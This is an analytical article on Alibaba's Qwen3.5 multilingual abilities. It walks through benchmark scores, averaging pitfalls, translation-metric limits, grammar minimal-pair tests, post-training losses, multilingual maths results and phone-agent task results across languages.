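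Qwen3.5 also beat the base models of three other Chinese developers on all of these tests. The gap between base-model scores on MMLU and its translation, MMMLU, shrank from 6.1 points to 2.8, the same pattern as on MMLU-ProX.

Most of the improvement on MMMLU and INCLUDE seems to come from pretraining. Qwen's model card for the 27B model lists scores of 83.4 on MMMLU and 81.0 on INCLUDE for post-trained Qwen3-235B-A22B. Post-trained Qwen3.5 scores 5.1 and 4.6 points higher, only slightly more than the difference between the base models. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the new model is larger.

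The Nova figures in this comparison are not on the same scale as the NOVA-63 figures for post-trained models. Both base models score 8 to 11 points higher than their post-trained versions, which is unlikely if the test was the same. Alibaba does not explain the difference, but it probably used different questions or a different scoring method.

### Smaller models

People who run Qwen3.5 on their own computers will mostly use the smaller models, whose scores differ widely. These figures come from the release post and the model cards:

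| Test | 397B | 27B | 9B | 2B | 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 88.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 63.1 | 44.3 |
| MMLU-ProX | 84.7 | 82.2 | 76.3 | 52.3 | 34.6 |
| NOVA-63 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| INCLUDE | 85.6 | 81.6 | 75.6 | 55.4 | 40.6 |
| Global PIQA | 89.8 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| PolyMATH | 73.3 | 71.2 | 57.3 | 26.1 | 8.2 |
| WMT24++ | 78.9 | 77.6 | 72.6 | 45.8 | 27.2 |
| MAXIFE | 88.2 | 88.0 | 83.4 | 60.6 | 39.2 |

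The 27B model stays within about four points of the largest one. The 9B model loses 10 points on INCLUDE and 16 on PolyMATH, but only about 6 in translation. At 2B, scores fall sharply on every benchmark, and the translation score is 33 points below the largest model's.

Smaller models also score lower in English, but down to the 2B model, their scores drop more in other languages. The gap between MMLU-Pro and MMLU-ProX is 3.1 points for the largest model, 3.9 for the 27B, 6.2 for the 9B and 14.2 for the 2B. A small model has fewer parameters to store what it learns, and performance probably drops first in languages that were rare in training.

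Guessing alone gives 50% on Global PIQA, so the smallest models' scores overstate how much they know. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. By this estimate, *k* is about 80% for the largest model, 39% for the 2B and 19% for the 0.8B.

An older model can also outperform a newer one that supports more languages. On the card for the 2B model, Qwen compares it with Qwen3-4B-2507, from the generation that supports 119 languages and dialects. The older model has about twice as many parameters and scores higher on all eight tests, by 13 points in translation. A user who needs Vietnamese on a small device may do better with the older model if it fits on the device.

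Most of these scores also come from the model reasoning at length before answering. The 2B model does not do this by default, and its MMMLU score falls from 63.1 to 56.9 without it.

### What an average hides

Here are two invented models with the same average on a test:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92 | 87 |
| Hindi | 91 | 86 |
| Polish | 91 | 85 |
| Vietnamese | 90 | 86 |
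| Yoruba | 56 | 76 |
| Average | 84 | 84 |

A Yoruba speaker should choose Model B, but couldn't tell that from the averages. A change of *d* points in one language changes an average over *n* languages by *d*/*n*, so each language counts for less when a test covers more of them. On WMT24++, which has 55 languages, a drop from 80 to 25 in one language would lower the average by one point.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Qwen3.5's 1.3-point gain over Qwen3-Max-Thinking in translation could mean that every language improved by 1.3 points, or that five languages improved by about 14 points each and the other 50 did not change.

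Chang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on their translated four-option questions. It answered 100% correctly in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, which is little better than guessing. Its average was still above 90%. Qwen3.5 may have similar weak spots that Alibaba's averages would not reveal.

### How many languages the tests reach

The language lists for MMMLU, MMLU-ProX, INCLUDE, PolyMATH and WMT24++ overlap heavily. Together they contain about 65 languages, without counting regional varieties such as Canadian French separately. Only Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof are missing from Alibaba's list for Qwen3. MMMLU includes Yoruba, WMT24++ includes Zulu, and MMLU-ProX includes all three. All the languages in INCLUDE and PolyMATH were already on the Qwen3 list, so those two tests don't measure performance in the languages Qwen3.5 added.

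MAXIFE also includes Zulu. With 23 and 14 languages, MAXIFE and NOVA-63 could include at most a few other added languages.

Global PIQA covers many more languages, with 141 language varieties in its current version. More than 30 of them are not on the Qwen3 list, including Hawaiian, Hausa, Igbo, Amharic, Kyrgyz, Lingala and Uyghur. The benchmark does not include Fijian, which Alibaba names as an addition. It is unclear how many of the 141 varieties Alibaba counts as supported, but even if it counted all of them, about 60 of the 201 languages and dialects would be untested.

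Chang and colleagues have revised Global PIQA since Qwen3.5's release, so Alibaba's score probably refers to an earlier version with fewer languages. Alibaba reports 87.5 for the 27B model. Chang and colleagues tested the same model, and no open-weight model in their study averaged more than 84.9% on the locally written questions. The revision may partly explain this discrepancy. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered the score of a model that normally reasons at length.

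Results for each language are on GitHub, covering Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 27B but not the largest one. They give a rough idea of quality in individual languages. With 100 questions per language, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score between 84% and 96%. A three-point difference between two languages could therefore easily be due to chance, but a 30-point difference is almost certainly real.

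The shortage of tests affects other developers too. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *MuBench* that developers often claim their new models support more and more languages, while the data for testing them remains limited. Their benchmark, built to help fill this gap, covers 61 languages.

The eight tests support the claim that Qwen3.5 is clearly better than Qwen3 in several dozen mostly large languages. The claim would extend to all 201 only if the added languages had improved similarly. That is doubtful because models usually perform worse in languages with little text online, and the added languages probably have less of it than most of the original 119.

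### Scoring translations with XCOMET-XXL

Seven of the eight tests check whether the model picks the right option, solves a problem or follows an instruction. Only WMT24++ directly measures how well the model writes in a language, and its score comes from another neural network, XCOMET-XXL.

XCOMET-XXL uses the English original and a human translation to predict how a human judge would rate the model's translation. It gives a score from 0 to 1, which Alibaba reports on a scale from 0 to 100. Its developers started with XLM-R, a network pretrained on web text in 100 languages, and trained it further on human ratings of translations.

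A metric that counts matching characters or words, such as chrF++, gives "The store is closed" a low score if the human translation is "The shop is shut", because the two share few words. XCOMET-XXL can detect that the sentences mean the same thing, so its scores usually agree better with human judgments in major languages.

But XCOMET-XXL needs training data in a language to evaluate it. Zulu, the one WMT24++ language missing from the Qwen3 list, is not among XLM-R's 100 languages, and neither are Yoruba, Hawaiian, Fijian and Maori. XLM-R was trained on some Xhosa, a close relative of Zulu, which probably helps. Hawaiian has only distant relatives in the training data, such as Indonesian and Malagasy, so the metric would have to rely heavily on names, numbers and borrowed words.

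Human ratings are even scarcer, covering only a few dozen language pairs, most of which involve major languages. For a language without ratings, XCOMET-XXL relies on error patterns learned from languages such as German and Chinese. It may miss a wrong noun class in Zulu, which has more than a dozen noun classes and requires other words to agree with them. It may also mark down a natural Zulu phrase because similar phrases were rare in its training data.

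These errors make scores hard to compare across languages. A score of 75 in Zulu and 75 in German may reflect quite different levels of quality, yet both count equally in the average. Comparing two models in the same language is safer because the metric's bias affects both. Even then, a model could gain from a writing style that happens to score well on the metric.

Human judges could measure the size of these errors. Liu and colleagues did this for MAXIFE by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades with human grades. The two agreed in 97.3% of cases for high-resource languages and 94.6% for low-resource ones. Alibaba has published no such check for its translation scores. If a few Zulu speakers rated 100 of Qwen3.5's translations, their ratings would be better evidence of how well it handles Zulu than the current average over 55 languages.

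## Grammar tests in 101 languages

Most of Alibaba's benchmarks check whether a model reaches the right answer, which it can do even in a language whose grammar it handles badly. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested grammar directly, by having six families of open-weight models, including Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, pick the correct sentence from pairs in 101 languages. Qwen3.5 beat Qwen3 at every resource level, but in the languages with the least text online it was right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

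### Minimal pairs

The test, called MultiBLiMP, consists of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, which makes one of them wrong. One English pair begins like this:

- Many details remain to be worked out
- Many details remains to be worked out

In the main version of the test, nobody asks the model which sentence is correct. The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence. The result is a tiny number, so researchers add logarithms instead:

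log *P*(sentence) = log *P*(*t*₁) + log *P*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + log *P*(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) + …

Here *t*₁ is the first token, and each later term is the log-probability of a token given the tokens before it. The model gets the pair right if the correct sentence has the higher total. Suppose a model gives "remain" a probability of 8% after "Many details" and "remains" a probability of 0.1%, and the rest of the sentence is equally probable either way. The correct sentence is then 80 times as probable as the wrong one. The difference between the two totals, called the margin, is ln 80, or about 4.4. A model that has learned nothing about the language should get about 50% of the pairs right.

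The comparison only works within a pair, because a sentence's probability also depends on what it is about. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In a good minimal pair, both sentences express the same message, so the difference in probability comes mainly from the grammar.

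### How a program built the pairs

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0* automatically from Universal Dependencies, a collection of real sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word. A program finds a subject and its verb, looks up another form of the verb and swaps it in to make the ungrammatical sentence in each pair. All the pairs test agreement, the rule that a verb or participle has to match its subject in number, person or gender.

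Some languages allow mismatches between subject and verb. In Turkish, *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *oğlanlar yürüyor* are both correct ways to say "the boys are walking", although only the first has a plural verb. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in the collection. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish, so the program makes pairs from this construction in Dutch but not in Turkish.

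If the counts are too small to be conclusive, the program keeps the construction, so some of the "wrong" sentences may be acceptable. This is most likely in languages with few marked sentences. Jumelet and colleagues checked only samples by hand because checking all 101 languages would have cost too much. Their paper describes 128,321 pairs, while Chen and Jumelet used a version with 121,305.

### Four ways of asking

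Chen and Jumelet tested each model in four ways:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | Each sentence on its own, without any instruction |
| English prompt | "The following is a sentence in German", then each sentence |
| Native prompt | A similar statement in German, then each sentence |
| Question | Both sentences, and a request to answer 1 or 2 for the correct one |

The direct method and the two prompt methods compare probabilities, while the question method uses the model's answer. The largest models they tested from the two Qwen generations were Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which both use about 3 billion parameters per token. These are their average scores in percent, with every language counting equally:

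| Method | Qwen3 base | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3 post-trained | Qwen3.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.37 | 83.45 | 78.14 | 82.44 |
| English prompt | 81.73 | 85.56 | 79.80 | 84.59 |
| Native prompt | 82.56 | 85.47 | 80.36 | 84.89 |
| Question | 71.40 | 81.91 | 68.67 | 80.48 |

Qwen3.5 gained 3 to 5 points when the researchers compared probabilities, but 10 to 12 points when they asked it a question. Besides knowledge of grammar, answering the question requires interpreting "grammatically correct", comparing two sentences and replying in the right format. Hu and colleagues argue that asking therefore systematically underestimates a model's knowledge of grammar. Meta's Llama 3 8B base model, for example, scored 80.88% on the probability comparison but 54.51% on the question.

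Much of Qwen3.5's extra gain on the question therefore probably comes from following instructions better. That still matters to users, because a model asked to proofread a letter has to report the errors, not just assign higher probability to the correct sentences.

Compared with the direct method, native prompts raised Qwen3.5's scores by 2.0 points for the base model and 2.5 for the post-trained one. Across all the post-trained models, they made almost no difference in high-resource languages but added an average of 2.8 points in the lowest-resource group, where a full translation of the prompt was available, so the direct method somewhat underestimates models in small languages. The true effect could be larger, because Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the prompts and Claude 4.6 Opus checked them, and both may make mistakes in languages like Abkhaz.

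### Results by resource level

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by the number of tokens in Common Crawl, a large public web crawl:

| Tier | Tokens in the crawl | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-high | More than 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish |
| High | 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish |
| Mid | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton |
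| Low or zero | 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic, Nheengatu |

Here are the direct scores of the base models, with Google's Gemma 4 31B for comparison:

| Tier | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5's gain | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-high | 97.03 | 97.91 | 0.88 | 98.86 |
| High | 93.15 | 95.56 | 2.41 | 97.77 |
| Mid | 81.06 | 86.36 | 5.30 | 88.22 |
| Low or zero | 63.26 | 66.25 | 2.99 | 68.61 |

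Qwen3.5's accuracy rose most in the mid tier, partly because Qwen3 had left little room for improvement in the higher tiers. The share of pairs the model got wrong fell by similar proportions in the three tiers of languages with at least a moderate amount of text (30% in super-high, 35% in high and 28% in mid), but by only 8% in the lowest tier.

After the same correction for guessing as on Global PIQA, Qwen3.5 scores about 33% on pairs in the lowest tier, compared with 73% in the mid tier and 91% in the high tier.

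The lowest tier is not a sample of the added languages, because about ten of its 36 languages are historical, such as Gothic, Hittite and ancient Egyptian, and Alibaba may never have meant to support them. But MultiBLiMP includes at least four living languages that were missing from Alibaba's list for Qwen3: Amharic, Kyrgyz and Uyghur in the mid tier, and Wolof in the lowest.

Gemma 4 31B leads Qwen3.5 in every tier, but it uses all 31 billion parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses 3.8 billion, so its compute needs are closer to Qwen3.5's. Its base model averaged 83.96% over all the languages, only half a point more than Qwen3.5's 83.45%.

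### The cost of post-training

Post-trained models usually did worse on the direct test than the base models they came from. The figures in brackets are the losses in percentage points:

| Tier | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.5 35B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-high | 94.65 (2.4) | 96.96 (0.9) | 91.79 (7.1) |
| High | 90.85 (2.3) | 94.36 (1.2) | 86.95 (10.8) |
| Mid | 78.01 (3.1) | 84.98 (1.4) | 76.96 (11.3) |
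| Low or zero | 61.58 (1.7) | 65.62 (0.6) | 61.08 (7.5) |

Qwen3.5 lost about one point on average in post-training, the least of the six families. Its lead over Qwen3 therefore grew, to 7.0 points in the mid tier and 4.0 in the lowest. Gemma 4 lost so much that it fell behind Qwen3.5 in every tier.

Jumelet and colleagues had already seen the same effect in older models. Across 42 models, post-training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points after they accounted for size and model family. The effect appears even in the English pair about the remaining details, where the base version of Gemma 4 31B preferred "remain" but the post-trained version wrongly preferred "remains".

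Part of the loss may come from the test itself. Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain text but formatted the sentences for post-trained models as chats, since that is how people use them. A sentence about a points system, with no request, is unusual in a chat, and this may distort the probabilities. When asked outright, the post-trained version of Gemma 4 answered 82.33% of the questions correctly, against 80.48% for Qwen3.5, so it had not forgotten as much grammar as its direct scores suggest.

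#### Why small languages lose more

In percentage points, the loss is not greatest in the lowest tier. Qwen3.5 even lost least there, though a model that starts near 50% has little to lose. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the loss by the base model's lead over guessing:

relative loss = (base − post-trained) / (base − 50)

For Qwen3.5 in the high tier, this gives 1.20 / 45.56, or 2.6%. The same calculation on the other tier averages gives:

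| Tier | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.5 35B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-high | 5.1% | 2.0% | 14% |
| High | 5.3% | 2.6% | 23% |
| Mid | 9.8% | 3.8% | 29% |
| Low or zero | 12.7% | 3.9% | 40% |

By this measure, the models lose more of the base model's ability in languages with less text. The pattern is strong for Gemma 4 and clear for Qwen3, but for Qwen3.5 the mid and lowest tiers are nearly equal.

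One reason is that base models make more close choices in small languages, and post-training tends to overturn close choices. Among the pairs that the base version of Gemma 4 31B got right, the median margin was 5.0 for those the post-trained version got wrong and 8.0 for those it also got right. In the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the two sentences were within one unit of each other, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, in 2.6% of pairs in the super-high tier and 14.2% in the lowest.

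Even at the same margin, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the super-high tier, depending on the model family. Chen and Jumelet suggest that post-training uses mostly high-resource languages and so weakens the models in the others. That is plausible, but they could not test it because none of the developers has published its post-training procedure in enough detail.

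#### Pairs lost and gained

Post-training also corrects some mistakes. Gemma 4 31B lost 14.5% of all pairs and gained 2.9%, a ratio of 5.0 to 1. Qwen3.5 had the lowest ratio of the six families, at 1.4 to 1. Its net loss averaged about one percentage point across languages. If its net loss over all pairs was similar, it lost roughly 3.5% of them and gained 2.5%.

The smaller Qwen3.5 models seem at first to contradict the general finding. On the direct test, the post-trained 4B and 9B models beat their own base models, by 0.6 and 2.1 points. With native prompts, however, the base model wins at every size:

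| Qwen3.5 model | Base, native prompt | Post-trained, native prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 77.93 | 76.10 | 1.83 |
| 2B | 80.91 | 79.23 | 1.68 |
| 4B | 82.84 | 81.34 | 1.50 |
| 9B | 84.87 | 83.55 | 1.32 |
| 35B-A3B | 85.47 | 84.89 | 0.58 |

The 4B and 9B base models gained more than 5 points each from a native prompt, so they probably did badly on the direct test because a single sentence gave them too little context. With the native prompt, the loss shrinks steadily as the models get larger.

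The effect of post-training also varies with the kind of grammar tested. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and post-trained Qwen3 models on two English tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the post-trained models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are".

### What an agreement test misses

Agreement is a small part of grammar, and some languages hardly have it. Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai verbs do not change to match their subjects, and MultiBLiMP includes none of the three. The benchmark is weighted heavily towards Indo-European languages, which tend to have this kind of agreement and plenty of annotated sentences. It also omits Hawaiian and Fijian, the two languages Alibaba singled out as additions. Wolof is its only Niger-Congo language, so the test provides almost no evidence about the African languages Alibaba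 mentioned.

MultiBLiMP is also fairly easy for languages with plenty of text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, average 95.8% across European languages with only 125 million parameters. On the 70 languages for which Jumelet and colleagues had a Goldfish model, the Goldfish models averaged 93.8%, while the post-trained Qwen3 14B averaged 88.2%. Since a far smaller model can learn the same rules, a high score is a modest achievement, and a low score often means that a language got too little attention in training.

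Models do much worse on harder tests. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses sentences written by linguists in 30 languages, including Fijian, to test rules that English does not have, such as the Finnish rule that the vowels of a suffix must fit those of the word. A model sees one sentence at a time and judges whether it is correct. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36, and most of the mistakes were bad sentences accepted as correct. The linguists chose sentences that current models find difficult, so the result exaggerates how often a model would miss an error in ordinary text, but it does show that a model can write fluently and still be a poor proofreader. *BLiMPPI* (2026) extends minimal pairs to words such as "ever", which need a negative or a question around them, but it covers Qwen3 and not Qwen3.5.

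### Few pairs and rough tiers

The number of pairs ranges from 7 for Gujarati to 4,615 for Old Russian, yet every language counts equally in its tier's average. In Warlpiri, an Australian language with 12 pairs, Qwen3 got two right and Qwen3.5 got three, a gain of 8.3 points from a single pair. In Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil, none of the 23 base models got more than two of the nine pairs right, although guessing would give four or five. Probably the models all favor a more common verb form, or some of the sentences labeled ungrammatical are actually grammatical.

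These tiny sets make the lowest tier's average uncertain. Given the number of pairs in each language, chance typically shifts it by about one point. Qwen3.5's three-point gain over Qwen3 is probably real, but its loss of 0.6 points in post-training could easily be noise. The small sets also seem to pull the average down. When Chen and Jumelet kept only the 12 largest sets in this tier, the Gemma 3 27B base model's score rose from 66.7% to 72.0%.

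The tiers are approximate because they are based on a public web crawl rather than the data Alibaba used. A language that is rare on the web may be better represented in PDF-like documents, which the Qwen team also used for Qwen3. Mislabelled pages can also distort the crawl counts for small languages. A low score in the lowest tier therefore cannot show how much text Alibaba collected in that language.

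The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the added languages, because Alibaba changed much else between the two generations. Qwen3.5 improved even on the seven languages in the super-high tier, all of which Qwen3 already supported. The larger vocabulary could affect the scores on its own, since Jumelet and colleagues found that a model is more likely to err when the tokenizer splits the correct verb form into more tokens than the wrong one. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the added languages and one without, would be a cleaner test, but only Alibaba has the data to do that.

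## Mathematics, agent tasks and value judgments in parallel languages

Three studies from 2026 tested Qwen3.5 in 11 to 15 languages each, on solving maths problems, completing tasks in phone apps, and judging the values in an answer. On school maths, the 27B model scored 98.0% in English and averaged 94.7% in 14 other languages. In the phone apps, the largest model completed more than three times as many tasks in English as in Hindi. Every language in the maths and phone studies was already on Alibaba's list of languages for Qwen3, so neither study tests the languages added in Qwen3.5.

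### Why repeat the same task

If a model gets 80% on an exam in French and 60% on a different exam in Hindi, its Hindi may be worse or the Hindi exam may be harder. Using the same questions in both exams rules out the second explanation.

A simple formula shows why. The log-odds of a success with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. We can think of them as a sum:

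log-odds of success = ability of the model − difficulty of the task − cost of the language

When one model does the same task in French and Hindi, subtracting the Hindi result from the French one cancels out the model's ability and the task's difficulty, leaving only the difference in how much each language lowers the result.

Scores on parallel versions of a task are comparable only if translation doesn't change the task. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared machine-translated maths problems in Icelandic with versions that native speakers had corrected. Average scores on the two sets were not equivalent within a tolerance of one percentage point. Scores from machine-translated tests therefore reflect the quality of the translation as well as the model's ability.

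### Maths problems from templates

Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, the maths test by Enevoldsen and colleagues, starts from 100 primary-school word problems and turns each one into a template. An invented example shows the idea:

- **Template:** [Name] buys [n] notebooks at [p] dollars each and pays with a [b]-dollar note. How much change does [name] get?
- **Answer:** b − n × p
- **Condition:** n × p must be less than b

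With n = 3, p = 4 and b = 20, the answer is 8. With n = 5, p = 3 and b = 50, it is 35. A program can produce millions of such variants, so a model gains little from seeing one in training, although it may still have learned the type of problem.

The team made 20 variants of each template in 15 languages, for a total of 30,000 problems. Native speakers corrected drafts written by language models and adapted the names, currencies and units. The team also reviewed every template that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, got wrong, and found that some questions were unclear. For example, a question about how much more likely one dice result was than another could be answered with a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

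Changing the units makes the problems slightly different across languages, but this seems harmless, since English scores with metric units were within one point of those with imperial units. Using new variants matters more. Across all models and languages, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on them than on the original questions, and this gap had no clear relation to how much text a language has online.

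### What predicts accuracy

The researchers fitted a regression to about 1.4 million answers from 35 open-weight models, some run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from features of the model and the language, with a separate adjustment for each template, language, model and model family. Without these adjustments, a family with many models could dominate the estimates.

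A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The table gives the effect of raising each feature by one standard deviation, or of turning reasoning on:

| Feature | Change | Effect in log-odds | Accuracy that was 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | +1.77 | 85% |
| Resource level | 7.3 times as many web pages | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning | On instead of off | +0.67 | 66% |
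| Typological distance | Grammar less like English | −0.25 | 44% |
| Relative fertility | More tokens per word than other models need | −0.04 | 49% |

Typological distance combines 103 features of grammar, such as word order and case marking. Relative fertility compares tokenizers within one language, and its effect is small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary fertility compares languages, but it correlates so strongly with typological distance (0.8) that the regression cannot separate their effects. Part of the −0.25 may therefore come from splitting words into many tokens.

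The resource effect of 0.77 applies to a model of about 7 billion parameters without reasoning. For a model 3.6 times larger, it falls to 0.51, and reasoning lowers it further to 0.31. Larger models and reasoning narrow the gap between languages with a lot of text and those with little. For languages whose grammar differs greatly from that of English, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that size didn't help in this way and reasoning gave only a weak, unstable benefit.

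The gap between English and other languages narrows with model size partly because English scores approach their ceiling. A model that already solves 98% of the English problems has almost no room to improve in English, so the gap shrinks as its other languages improve. Among models that scored below 90% in English, the narrowing effect of size was smaller (0.19, down from 0.27) but still clear.

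In languages with less text, the models also mentioned fewer of the numbers needed for the calculation, found fewer of the intermediate results and, above all, gave fewer correct final answers. Weak reading of the question therefore explains only part of the problem.

Resource level and the other language features account for 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how well a particular model does in a particular language. The regression can therefore predict that Marathi will be harder than Dutch, but not which model will do unusually badly in Marathi.

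The regression's predictions of a model's accuracy were off by an average of 6.0 points for a language it had not seen. Adding results on ten templates in that language reduced the error to 4.2 points. Translating ten templates into Hawaiian would take little work and allow a first test of Alibaba's claim. Relying on the forecast alone would be risky, because none of the 15 languages has as little text as Hawaiian.

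### Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on the same problems

To keep model sizes comparable, the team left out mixture-of-experts models, and therefore Alibaba's 397B flagship. These are the results for the other models on the new variants, with reasoning on:

| Model | English | Average of the other 14 | Gap | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.8 | 87.1 | 7.6 | Icelandic, 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.5 | 89.3 | 8.2 | Marathi, 66.2 |
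| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 89.4 | 6.1 | Icelandic, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0 | 91.2 | 6.7 | Marathi, 73.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 | 92.8 | 4.7 | Icelandic, 89.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.0 | 94.7 | 3.3 | Marathi, 90.2 |

Qwen3.5 improved on Qwen3 by about two points in languages other than English at every size. In the two smaller pairs, English improved slightly more, so the gap between English and the other languages did not shrink. Only the 27B model narrowed the gap, although it is smaller than the Qwen3 model it was compared with. On MMLU-ProX, the gap fell by more than half, but that comparison involved Alibaba's largest models, and the improvement may not extend to small ones.

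The lowest-scoring language changed from Icelandic with Qwen3-8B to Marathi with Qwen3.5-9B. Icelandic rose from 84.0% to about 92%. Marathi fell to 73.6% from at least 84.0%, since no language scored lower than Icelandic with Qwen3-8B. A single score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a fall of more than 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop is much larger without reasoning. Qwen3-4B solved 67.3% of the Marathi problems, while Qwen3.5-4B solved only 35.7%. The 27B model, at 90.2%, shows no clear loss.

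Marathi has more than 80 million speakers and was on the Qwen3 list, so performance in a language can decline even when the language remains supported. The cause is unclear. Qwen2.5-72B also did worst in Marathi, which suggests that Qwen3's training data suited the language unusually well. Formatting may also play a part, because the models had to put the final number in a marked box. Across all models, they did so in 94.5% of German answers but only 77.1% of Marathi ones. The scoring program marked answers it could not read as wrong, even if the arithmetic was right.

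The 9B model's other scores do not rise with the number of speakers either. With reasoning, it solved about 95% of the problems in Estonian, which has roughly a million speakers, but 87.5% in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. It scored 95.2% in Chinese and 90.9% in Russian.

Reasoning helps the small models most. It raised Qwen3.5-4B from 93.7% to 97.5% in English and from 76.9% to 89.3% in the other languages, which halved the gap. However, Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged only 10.7% without reasoning, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, from the previous generation, averaged 23.5%. With reasoning on, the 0.8B model produced almost empty answers 95% of the time, so the researchers excluded that setting from the regression.

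### Agent tasks in 11 languages

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email program, to carry out tasks. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translates an English test of agents into ten languages. Each task runs on a simulated phone filled with an invented person's emails, contacts and appointments. In one task, the agent has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email it to a broker.

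There are 640 tasks per language, in four equal groups:

| Group | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Execution | Carry out a series of actions |
| Search | Find and combine information |
| Adaptability | Adjust when circumstances change |
| Ambiguity | Notice an unclear request and ask about it |

A program compares the agent's actions with a list of required ones, and a language model checks any text the agent writes. An agent fails the task if it takes too many actions, for example by creating a calendar event with a mistake, deleting it and creating it correctly.

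Translating a simulated phone is harder than translating an exam question because names must be translated consistently. If an instruction and the calendar translate an event's name differently, the agent may never find the event. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B translate the phone's contents first, then built a glossary of recurring names and used it to translate the instructions. People checked only some of the translations.

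Four Qwen3.5 models attempted the tasks. The figures are percentages completed on one attempt:

| Language | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 27B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.8 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| Italian | 10.2 | 14.2 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| Spanish | 13.9 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| Portuguese | 11.2 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| French | 12.5 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Indonesian | 14.7 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 21.6 |
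| German | 11.6 | 13.1 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| Turkish | 7.8 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 17.7 |
| Chinese | 7.7 | 11.9 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Japanese | 4.7 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Hindi | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 |

The 27B model is the only one of the four that uses all its parameters for every token. It beat the 122B model in every language and came close to the 397B model, which it outperformed in Japanese. It is probably the best of the four for running an agent on one's own hardware.

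The low scores partly reflect the setup, since results can depend heavily on the software that connects a model to its tools. Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored near zero with the software that the Qwen models used, so the researchers tested it with another program. They also ran the Qwen3.5 models at low reasoning effort, but a higher setting did not improve the 397B model's results.

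The later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did much better overall, but it had the widest gap between English and the other languages among the seven agents in the main comparison. With three attempts per task, it completed 56.6% of tasks in English and averaged 38.2% in the other languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 62.2% in English and averaged 53.4% in the other languages.

The gap seems to have little to do with arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 made errors in quantities about as often in other languages as in English. They failed more often in other languages mainly because they took too many or too few actions and wrote unsuitable replies. High maths scores in a language are therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well in it.

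### Does a larger model narrow the gap?

The maths study found that larger models narrow the gap between languages, but Caciolai and colleagues concluded that it does not close with scale and even widens. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, the difference between English and the average of the other ten languages grew from 8.1 to 12.7 points.

Much of the disagreement comes from the unit. The agent study measured gaps in percentage points and the maths study in log-odds. Here is the gap between English and Hindi in both:

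| Model | English | Hindi | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 17.8% | 3.0% | 14.8 | 1.95 |
| 122B-A10B | 19.7% | 6.6% | 13.1 | 1.25 |
| 27B | 27.5% | 7.3% | 20.2 | 1.57 |
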